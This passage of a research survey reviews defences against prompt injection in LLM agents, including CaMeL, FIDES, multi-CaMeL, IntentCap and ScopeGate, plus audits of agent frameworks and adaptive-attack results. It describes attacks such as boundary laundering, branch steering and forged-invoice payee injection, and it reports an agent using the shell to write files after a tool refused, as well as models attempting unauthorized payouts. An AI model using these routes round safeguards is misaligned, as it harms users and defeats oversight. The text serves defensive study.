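The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder there. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It attaches a tag to the email that records its source and who may read it. (CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data and don't grant an agent permission to act.)

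The quarantined model must return something in the format of an email address, but an attacker's address has that format too. The interpreter therefore tags the address as derived from the email. In general, if the program computes y from the values x₁ to xₙ, then

sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ).

When the program reaches the call that sends the email, the interpreter runs that tool's policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions. In Willison's example, the email goes out if the recipient's address is known and trusted; otherwise the user has to approve it. An injection can change the address but can't add a step to the program, and the changed address still has to pass the policy. A payee copied from an invoice would also carry the invoice's tag to the payment call.

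CaMeL's published 2025 results on AgentDojo show one successful attack in 949 cases. *LACUNA* (2026) reproduces them for OpenAI's o4-mini model at its high reasoning setting. The agent completed 81.4% of the user's tasks in the office suite, 74.3% in travel, 68.6% in Slack and 62.5% in banking. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of attacked cases (90 of 144 in banking, for instance), so they probably measure completion under attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a 67% completion rate for CaMeL under its strict default policy.

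The policies can reduce task completion and create work for users. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL's developers acknowledge, in a passage Willison quotes, that users have to write and maintain the policies. Users who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them.

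### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

CaMeL's planner writes its whole program before it has seen any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planner choose one call at a time. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. A summary of a trusted note and an untrusted note is labeled untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one note, and Ben and Carl may read the other, only Ben may read the summary.

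When a tool returns data less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Before each tool call, it checks that any consequential action is based on trusted data and that information goes only to people allowed to read it. A policy can be more selective, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in the body.

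Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. Suppose the user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no, and then show that answer to the planner. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among k options at most log₂ k bits, which leaves no room for an instruction. The policy can let the planner act on such answers. But whoever wrote the emails can still determine the answer and supply the details of the event.

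Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With the policies on, AgentDojo scored three attacks as successful, but on inspection none of them was. Without the policies, 21 attacks really succeeded, compared with 152 for an ordinary planner. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks, and how many tasks in each environment require steps that depend on the data.

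| | Office suite | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary planner, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Tasks whose steps depend on the data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Some of the loss is due to the model, which confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But better models can't recover all of the loss. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data was. Several banking tasks aren't data-independent because they ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions, as its designers intended. Somebody other than the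 user may have written the file, and a rule based on where text came from can't tell honest instructions from forged ones. The tests also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so the results don't show how much those answers would help.

A planner can anticipate more situations by writing more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 conditional branches, compared with about five and four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models that could watch the screen as they worked.

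Each branch in the plan also gives an attacker another option. Foerster and colleagues call an attack "branch steering" when a false observation sends the program down a branch the planner wrote for some other situation. The attacker can't add an action but may be able to choose among those already in the plan. They tested cross-checks, such as asking a second model what is on the screen, and describe any such protection as probabilistic.

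### When one secured agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that several agents, each running CaMeL, can still form an insecure system. They built such a system from an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A record in the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outsider.

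The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans because neither planner saw the record. But the orchestrator's program put the summary in the message that gave the notification agent its task. The notification agent treated that message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction as trusted text and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

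They also prove that this problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data. If the agent with that tool has a sub-agent, some user request will make it put the tool's result into the sub-agent's instructions. If that agent has a parent but no sub-agent, some request will make the parent call it once, receive the result, and put that result into the instructions for a second call. In both cases, untrusted text reaches a planner. The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough to carry out such requests, and it doesn't show that typical requests are unsafe, only that an unsafe one exists.

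The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call to a sub-agent two channels. The sub-agent's planner reads the instruction from one, while the other carries variables that the planner can refer to by name but whose contents it can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the tags on variables as they pass between agents. In the example, the notification agent would receive an instruction to send the supplied text to the colleague, with the summary passed as a variable.

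Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised sub-agents and ran the 949 attack cases with each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% represents about nine successful attacks in 4,745 cases. All of them used boundary laundering against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence for the second channel, and the argument from its design is much stronger.

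The second channel seems to reduce task completion only slightly beyond the drop CaMeL already causes. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Neither version stops a sub-agent from returning false data, which happened even without an attacker. When a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a different machine or period. The orchestrator's program, written in advance, continued as if it had received the data it requested. A hijacked sub-agent could substitute data in the same way, and the sources recorded in the tags would still be correct. The tests also ran without any policies on data, and the guarantee covers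 only hierarchies in which each sub-agent has one parent. Confining agents that share memory or communicate as equals remains an open problem.

### Side channels

Tags follow data from one variable to the next, but a program's behaviour can also reveal information. Tallam and Miller list three such side channels in CaMeL: how many times a loop runs, whether an error occurs, and how long a step takes. If a program contacts a website once for every unread message, the site's owner can count the messages without receiving any of them.

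Garby and colleagues identify two further leaks. The first occurs because CaMeL updates a variable's tag only on the branch the program takes. If a secret causes the program to skip changing a public variable, the variable keeps its public tag even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. The second leak comes from the ordinary Python code around the interpreter, which retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, but it inherits the faulty tags, so its interpreter could sometimes miss an instruction that depends on a tool's output.

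These leaks seem less dangerous than a false address. The planner writes the program from the user's request alone, so an attacker who controls only an email must wait for a request whose program happens to contain such a pattern.

FIDES controls the data that calls contain, but its guarantee excludes side channels, such as what an outsider can infer from the order or timing of those calls. Costa and colleagues argue that a stronger rule would be too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

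Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for a small programming language they designed. If two runs differ only in their secrets, an outsider sees the same outcomes with the same probabilities, except that one run may fail to finish. The theorem does not cover timing. They checked the proof in Lean, and it covers the interpreter that serves as the harness and calls the model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when CaMeL ran without policy checks.

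### Valid approval of a false claim

If an orchestrator can't trust a report, it could require a signed approval before it acts. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested this with simulated tasks such as reimbursing an expense. Each task had two versions that looked identical to the model, but the claim of approval was true in only one of them.

A tool outside the model carried out the action only if the right people had signed. For an action x, let 𝒬ₓ be the collection of groups whose joint signatures are enough. The authority cut is the size of the smallest such group:

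κ(x) = min |Q|, taken over every Q in 𝒬ₓ.

κ(x) is 1 if a single person can approve, and 2 if approval takes any two of three people. An attacker who controls fewer than κ(x) signers can't produce a valid approval of a false claim, as long as the keys are independent and the honest signers don't sign claims they can't support.

When the approval was invalid, Llama 4 Maverick still requested the action in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%. GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The tool carried out none of these requests, as its rules guarantee. When the attacker controlled enough signers, the approval of the false claim was valid, and the tool carried out the action in every trial. Only Llama took part in this test, because the other candidates failed an entry check that partly depended on their behavior. The test shows that a signature check can't detect a false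 claim with a valid approval, but it doesn't show how often models would be fooled.

Evidence of authority made models more likely to act on claims but no better at telling true claims from false ones. In an earlier experiment, authenticated delegation raised the rate at which Claude chose to act on false claims by 33 to 42 percentage points, and raised the rate for true claims by a similar amount. This was almost inevitable, since nothing visible to the model distinguished the two. Requiring more signatures can also stop legitimate work. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims.

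### Permissions that depend on the source

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes that a permission should specify where each detail of an action may come from. Its system, IntentCap, distinguishes four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions such as skill files, tool definitions, and whatever the agent encounters while it works. Reports from sub-agents belong to the last group, which can supply data but never a destination. The user's request determines destinations and approvals.

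In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open one issue in a named code repository. Hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. A language model drafts a short-lived permission to open the issue, and ordinary software checks it. The repository's name must match a passage in the user's request, so the check rejects the attacker's repository, but it allows the issue's text to come from the PDFs. The permission covers one issue and expires after use, and any permission the agent delegates must be narrower. AgentCap's provenance check works similarly, but its policies mark which details are sensitive for each tool.

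Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap's checker wrongly accepted none of them. When they treated all four sources as one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events, or 94%. The replay tested the checker on recorded events, not on a live agent under attack. They have not yet measured end-to-end attack success or tested attacks on the labelling of sources.

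Under these rules, a hijacked mail reader could report a forged invoice but couldn't supply the payee. As with AgentCap, a genuine invoice from a new supplier would go unpaid until the user named the supplier or approved the account. The mail reader could still influence anything that counts as data, including the text of the issue in the PDF example, which another agent may later read.

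## Inspections of agent frameworks and deployed systems

The brokers described so far are research prototypes. Most people who use agents rely on finished products or on systems that developers built with a framework, a software library for connecting models to tools. The default settings of these systems largely determine how much a hijacked sub-agent can do. Researchers can inspect the defaults by reading code and documentation or by submitting scripted tool calls. An inspection can show that a check is missing, but not how often attackers exploit the gap.

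### LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP

Besides building their simulated broker, Dantuluri and Sundi examined the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, as well as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. For example, an email provider can offer an MCP server with tools for searching and sending messages, and any application with an MCP client can call them. The server may run on the user's computer or remotely over the internet.

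Only the LangGraph finding comes from running the software. Dantuluri and Sundi built a real LangGraph workflow, had a script propose tool calls in place of the model, and checked whether the tools ran. For CrewAI and AutoGen they read the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the July 2026 version of its authorization specification.

By default, none of the three frameworks prevents any of the four threats that Dantuluri and Sundi tested their broker against: misuse of an agent's legitimate authority, theft of its credential, use of permissions its task doesn't require, and a compromised sub-agent.

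MCP partly protects against one of these, the stolen credential. Each access token must name the server it is for, so a token for the mail server should not work at the bank. Tokens are also short-lived, and the server checks them outside the client's model. But the specification doesn't require permissions to shrink when one agent delegates to another. In Dantuluri and Sundi's more detailed ratings of MCP, one table lists partial support for revocation and none for audit, while another lists the reverse.

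When they call a framework vulnerable, they mean only that its defaults don't prevent the threat. They describe the weaknesses as missing features rather than exploitable defects. They also note that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so confinement is left to the developer. This is arguably reasonable, since the makers of a general-purpose library can't know which accounts a particular business pays, but a developer who relies on the defaults gets no confinement.

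### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

Mellafe Zuvic (2026) independently reached much the same conclusion in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. The audit covered three frameworks (LangChain, the closely related LangGraph, and LlamaIndex) and Stripe's toolkit for agents.

The audit distinguishes exposing a tool from authorizing a call. Exposing a tool means putting it on the list of tools an agent can call. Authorizing a call means deciding whether that call, with its specific details, is allowed for this user in this session. A customer-service agent needs the refund tool, but whether it may send €5,000 to an account number it found in an email is a separate decision. The framework may check that the account number has the right format, but an attacker's number would also pass that check.

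LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let developers choose which tools to expose, but none authorizes individual calls by default. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool that the model named, usually check the form of the input, and run it. LlamaIndex does a similar lookup. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an ordinary error to the model and raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and works with a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment reference the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic read only public code, and Stripe's remote servers may make further checks that this code doesn't show.

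Developers can have a person approve a call, but they have to build that step themselves. Mellafe Zuvic treats the results as documented design choices that leave the checking to whoever builds the application, and does not claim that any of the products has a specific vulnerability.

### ScopeGate and its tests

Mellafe Zuvic's own broker, ScopeGate, adds the missing decision. It refuses calls to any tool its policy doesn't list, then checks restricted details, such as the payee, against a list of approved values. A payment amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling. To limit repeated payments, some calls must also carry a trusted key that identifies the request. ScopeGate runs a call only if it passes every check, and refuses the call if any error occurs.

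People have to write the policy, and no model output may influence it, even during drafting. CapScope, Progent and IntentCap all have a language model draft permissions, so none of them would meet this condition. The condition removes one way an injection could widen the policy. The drawback, as with AgentCap and IntentCap, is that a legitimate new supplier isn't paid until somebody approves it.

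In the main demonstration, a script stood in for a hijacked model and proposed replacing a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate blocked the same call because the new account was not on the approved list. LlamaIndex showed the same gap as LangChain in a companion test.

Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 unauthorized calls written in advance, with disguised account names, wrong data types, altered tool names, strange amounts or missing keys. ScopeGate allowed none. An earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", because a simple comparison with the ceiling failed to catch it. These tests exposed the error, and Mellafe Zuvic fixed it.

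Another test used a language model, GLM-5.2, as the attacker. It received the reason for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized calls. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed.

The remaining tests put live models in charge of simulated payments. Latam-GPT, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o-mini each attempted an unauthorized payout in ten out of ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every one. In a wider set of scenarios, Latam-GPT attempted 11 harmful actions, and ScopeGate refused them all. Other models might have attempted fewer. In a companion benchmark, 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of cases on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Mellafe Zuvic suggests that companies are likely to choose the cheaper models for high-volume work, but has no data on which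 models they run.

ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a test with two models, and all four in a separate test with Latam-GPT. Ten calls are too few to show that it rarely refuses legitimate ones. A broker that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time.

### What sub-agents inherit in OpenClaw

The ScopeGate audit covers single agents. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines what happens when an agent starts other agents, mainly in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. It models the agents as a tree in which every sub-agent has one parent, and sets out rules that a secure system should satisfy.

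- **Memory.** A sub-agent receives all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none, according to the mode chosen for it, and can read nothing beyond that.
- **Resources.** A sub-agent can use only the tools and services that its role requires. If ρ(b) is the role of sub-agent b and τ(ρ(b)) is the set of resources authorized for that role, then Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)).
- **Termination.** An agent can stop only the sub-agents it started itself, except that the main agent can stop any of them.

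They extend the memory rule to cover changes over time, so that a sub-agent stops acting on information once its parent corrects or withdraws it.

OpenClaw violated all three rules and the extension. Cai and colleagues describe their installation as stock, but they had enabled command-line access, which matters for the result on resources. OpenClaw's tool policy gave sub-agents every available tool except four that manage sessions, regardless of the sub-agent's role.

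To test memory, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a particular word came up. They then started a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history, and it followed the same rule. An instruction that an attacker had planted in the main agent's memory could spread in the same way. In the termination test, a sub-agent that reported Bitcoin prices stopped another that was tracking them. In the resource test, a sub-agent made lasting changes to the computer that were unrelated to its original task. In the last test, on outdated information, the main agent recorded that a file was safe, and the record remained even after a sub-agent changed the file.

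Cai and colleagues reproduced the behaviour with models from five other companies, which supports their view that the problem lies in the framework. But they don't report success rates, and in the termination and resource tests they gave the instructions directly to the sub-agent. The demonstrations therefore show that nothing outside the model stopped these actions, but they don't show how often text planted in a web page would trigger them.

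OpenClaw's security policy covers only a personal assistant with "one trusted operator", according to *SudoBench* (2026), which traced how OpenClaw and three related systems handle messages. The developers closed an issue about OpenClaw's limited use of the sender's identity, marking it as not planned. They assume that an order typed into a sub-agent's chat comes from the owner and should be obeyed. That assumption doesn't help when the agent reads a stranger's email. *SudoBench* found that none of the four systems can tell the user's instructions from instructions inside a document, and that the model makes every authorization decision except those about a few owner-only tools.

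Two other assistants, Hermes and Agent Zero, did somewhat better. Their sub-agents carry out only single tasks and start from a prompt written for their role instead of a copy of the parent's memory. This limits how far a planted instruction spreads and avoids the termination problem. Neither assistant restricts tools by role, though Hermes asks the user to confirm some dangerous commands. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results more to missing features than to deliberate security design, so the advantage could disappear as the products add features.

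They also propose a registry that, much like the brokers in earlier trials, fixes each sub-agent's permissions at startup and checks every later call. They explain how it would have blocked the termination and resource demonstrations, but do not report testing it.

### Sub-agent permissions in Claude Code and Codex

Finished products generally come with more protection than frameworks do. The widely used coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let users restrict each sub-agent, but by default a sub-agent inherits much of what its parent can do.

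According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as of November 2026, a sub-agent in Claude Code receives all the tools available in the main conversation except a few, including the tool for asking the user questions. Most sub-agents run in the background, where they lose some other built-in tools but keep file editing, the command line, web access and every tool from an MCP server. A user can restrict a sub-agent's tools by listing which are permitted or forbidden. Two built-in research sub-agents, Explore and Plan, cannot use the editing tools.

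Claude Code's permission mode determines which tool calls need approval. Anthropic warns that if the parent agent skips permission checks, accepts edits automatically or has a model judge each call, all its sub-agents do the same. Anthropic states that explicit prohibitions apply even when the agent skips other permission checks.

The third of those modes, auto, matters most in practice. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide, reports that interactive sessions have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283 unless the user or organisation changes the setting. Of the five defences that Sharma and colleagues measured with Ajar, auto mode let through the largest share of calls that the task didn't need.

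Codex relies more on a sandbox, which the operating system enforces and which typically limits the agent to the current project, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation. OpenAI also states that network access stays off unless the user enables it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the sandbox sets the technical limits, while the approval policy determines when Codex must ask to go beyond them. Users can also turn on a feature that approves certain requests automatically.

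OpenAI's *Subagents*, as it stood in June 2026, states that Codex sub-agents inherit the sandbox policy. By default they cannot start further sub-agents, and an action that needs fresh approval fails if nobody is there to give it. A user can define a read-only sub-agent for reviewing code. But Codex passes on any permission changes the user makes during the session, even if the sub-agent's own file sets different defaults. A user who loosens the main agent's permissions for one job may therefore also loosen the reviewer's.

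*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode's sub-agents inherit only their parent's prohibitions. A sub-agent's other permissions come from its own settings, so it may be allowed to do something its parent has no permission to do, as long as the parent isn't explicitly prohibited from doing it.

### What happened when researchers tested coding agents

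In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in isolated containers to see where their limits held in practice, rather than relying on documentation. They gave all three the same model so that differences in behaviour would come from the surrounding software. In some tests, they replaced the model with a script to show what the software would allow regardless of what a model did.

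The test checked whether a sub-agent could write a file outside the project folder, with five runs of each product in each of three permission modes. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write the file if and only if its parent could. This agrees with the documentation and confirms that delegation alone does not narrow an agent's permissions. The test did not cover auto mode or the restrictions that users can add.

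A restriction on one tool may also fail to cover another, which leaves mediation incomplete. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even when approval prompts were turned off. But in all five runs with a live model, the agent used the command line to write a file there, in four cases after the file tool had refused.

This finding bears on an example in Anthropic's documentation, which defines a "safe-researcher" sub-agent that can read and search files and use the command line. The documentation states that this sub-agent can't write files. It does lack the dedicated editing tools, but it could still write files with ordinary shell commands unless permission rules or a sandbox around the command line prevent it.

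Li and colleagues also looked at the reports that sub-agents send back. Each product labels a report with its sender, and the researchers had a sub-agent write a false label into the text of its report. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the whole report in a format that kept the false label separate from the real one. In Codex, the false label looked the same as a real one. The researchers did not test whether the false label changed what the orchestrator did.

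Some protections worked as intended. Claude Code and Codex can both use a model to approve or refuse actions, and when Li and colleagues made that model return errors or no answer, both products blocked the action. The researchers did not try to persuade either model to approve something harmful. They caution that five identical results out of five are consistent with a true rate as low as 57%, and that each finding applies to one version of the product.

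### MCP servers on the public internet

Agents can also reach services that their developers don't control. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for live MCP servers and checked how each one identified its callers. Two search engines for internet-connected systems gave them 28,715 candidates, of which 7,973 responded as MCP servers. They reviewed 100 of these by hand and found that only one was not an MCP server.

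| How the server identifies callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth, a standard for granting access through a login | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The MCP specification at first had no authentication requirements for remote servers and adopted OAuth in March 2025, which may explain part of this. The share of servers without authentication also overstates the immediate danger, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. The search could not find servers on private networks, which may lack authentication more or less often.

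One open server belonged to a company's customer-management system. The company had meant it for internal use, but anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The server required no authentication, so an attacker could read this data without manipulating an agent through prompt injection. A broker that checked only the company's own agents would not have protected the records.

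Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. On 114 of the servers, anyone could register a client application and choose where the server would send the result of a user's login. This can let an attacker take over the account of a user who approves a misleading request. Unlike the missing defaults in LangGraph or CrewAI, these are exploitable defects, and the researchers obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Zhou and colleagues could test only servers that let clients register automatically, and automatic registration was itself the most common source of flaws, so the 119 are not typical of all OAuth servers.

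A later scan, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found about 640 live servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. It found authentication deficiencies in 380, or 92%. These deficiencies include more than missing authentication, and the scan located servers differently from the earlier study, so the two studies don't show that the problem grew.

Better authentication would have protected the customer records, but it does little against injection, because a hijacked sub-agent connects with its user's genuine credentials.

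## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

The AgentDojo trials of Progent and AgentCap used attacks written before either broker existed. Real attackers can rewrite a failed attack and try again. When researchers did the same, they broke most of the defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text. Brokers have held up better so far, but researchers have tested few of them and have hardly tried the attacks most likely to work.

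### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, every defence faces the same planted texts, so a low success rate shows only that it can handle those texts. In an adaptive test, the attacker plants a text, sees what happens and revises it. Let s(x, d) be the share of cases in which text x succeeds against defence d. A fixed test with text x₀ measures s(x₀, d), while an adaptive test looks for

max s(x, d), taken over every text x that the attacker tries.

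This maximum can only rise as the attacker tries more texts, so a failed adaptive attack puts no upper limit on how well a better attacker could do. Some attackers learn only whether an attack worked, while others know the defence's design or can read a filter's internal scores.

An adaptive attacker can succeed much more often when allowed repeated attempts. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, working as a coding agent. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

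### Twelve broken defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported attacks on twelve published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power and, for some defences, details of the design.

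| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that restate the task or mark untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters that flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
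| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% and 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers guard against users who want harmful content, and the other ten defences guard against prompt injection. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for matching tool calls, but the attack on it succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker did not know about this check.

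Human attackers did better than the automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants defeated every challenge. On a selected subset, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while automated search succeeded in 69%.

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven of the same defences and two small open models in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks.

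Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks covered only 40, which He and colleagues picked because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. Within those 40 cases, six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded on average 33.8% of the time with PIGuard and 32.1% with no defence, so the filter gave no measurable protection.

Neither study included a broker. All the defences tested depend on how a model, either the agent or a separate filter, responds to the attacker's text. He and colleagues left out CaMeL and a similar system, IPIGuard, because they saw no fair way to compare these systems on current benchmarks. A plan fixed in advance makes the injection irrelevant in some tasks and removes information the agent needs in others.

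### Deceiving a filter and facing a broker

To beat a filter, an attacker needs text that gets past it and still manipulates the agent. The same request can take countless forms, and the attacker can keep searching for one that the filter does not recognise.

A broker checks only the action a sub-agent proposes, not the text the sub-agent has read. If the broker fixes the sub-agent's permissions before the sub-agent reads anything untrusted, the attacker's wording cannot change R(s), the set of actions the sub-agent can reach.

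That leaves the attacker two main routes. One is to stay within the granted permissions and find a harmful action already in R(s). If a sub-agent may pay any account named on an invoice, the attacker only needs to get a false account number onto the invoice.

The attacker's other route is to corrupt the policy. In Progent, for example, the language model that revises the rules may read text the attacker wrote. The reachable set R(s, x) then depends on that text, x, and the attacker looks for an x that puts the action they want into the set.

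An attacker could also look for a bug in the broker, or for a tool the broker doesn't cover, but rewording an email does little to exploit either.

The 90% success rates against filters therefore don't apply to brokers. But they show that a good score on fixed attacks can be badly misleading, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the published evidence for brokers also comes from fixed attacks.

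### AutoDojo's attacks on ten defences

Ma, Li and colleagues tested brokers and filters against the same adaptive attacker in *AutoDojo*, which first appeared in June 2026. The attacker is a language model that rewrites a planted text over six rounds. It isn't told which defence the agent uses, and its only feedback is how many times each version succeeded. Each text has to work across several user requests, because a real attacker usually can't predict what the user will ask for.

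The main tests used 389 AgentDojo cases from banking, travel and Slack. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, seven of the ten defences limited the fixed attack to a success rate of 12.6% or less. The adaptive attack succeeded more often than the fixed one against four of those seven (PIGuard, DataFilter, ProtectAI and DRIFT), but not against Progent, ROPE or CaMeL.

| Defence, with GPT-4o-mini | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed without attack |
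|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT (plan and permissions, with a model as judge) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent (rules for each call) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE (rules on where details come from) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL (fixed program and data policies) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

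The adaptive rate is sometimes the lower of the two because Ma and colleagues required a newly written text, even when an existing one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text succeeded more often, so Progent's rate on this model is at least 8.2%.

Against Progent, the adaptive attack did slightly better than the fixed one on three of the other four models. Its success rate was 3.6%, up from 1.5%, with Gemini-2.5-Flash, 4.6%, up from 2.8%, with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and 0.5%, up from zero, with Claude Haiku 4.5. These are differences of a few cases, and Ma and colleagues, who ran each test once, advise against reading much into small gaps. With Progent, the success rate was at most 8.2% on any model under either attack.

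The rates for Progent and DRIFT are a lower bound for another reason. Both use a helper model, which revises the rules in Progent and judges the agent's calls in DRIFT. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks with one helper model and ran the final tests with another, GPT-4o. An attacker who practised against the defence's actual helper model might succeed more often.

One of the successful attacks on PIGuard resembles the forged invoice from earlier sections. The user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker's text was written as a bill payable to the attacker's account. No sentence in it read as an instruction, so the filter removed nothing and the agent paid.

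Requests like that one, which name an action but leave a detail such as the payee to a document, account for 24 of the 30 successful adaptive attacks on Progent with GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attack's success rate was 10.1% on these requests and 3.1% on requests that specified everything. Under the fixed attack, the two rates were nearly equal. This fits the idea that attackers do best where a broker has to leave a detail open, although Ma and colleagues did not report which rule had allowed each call.

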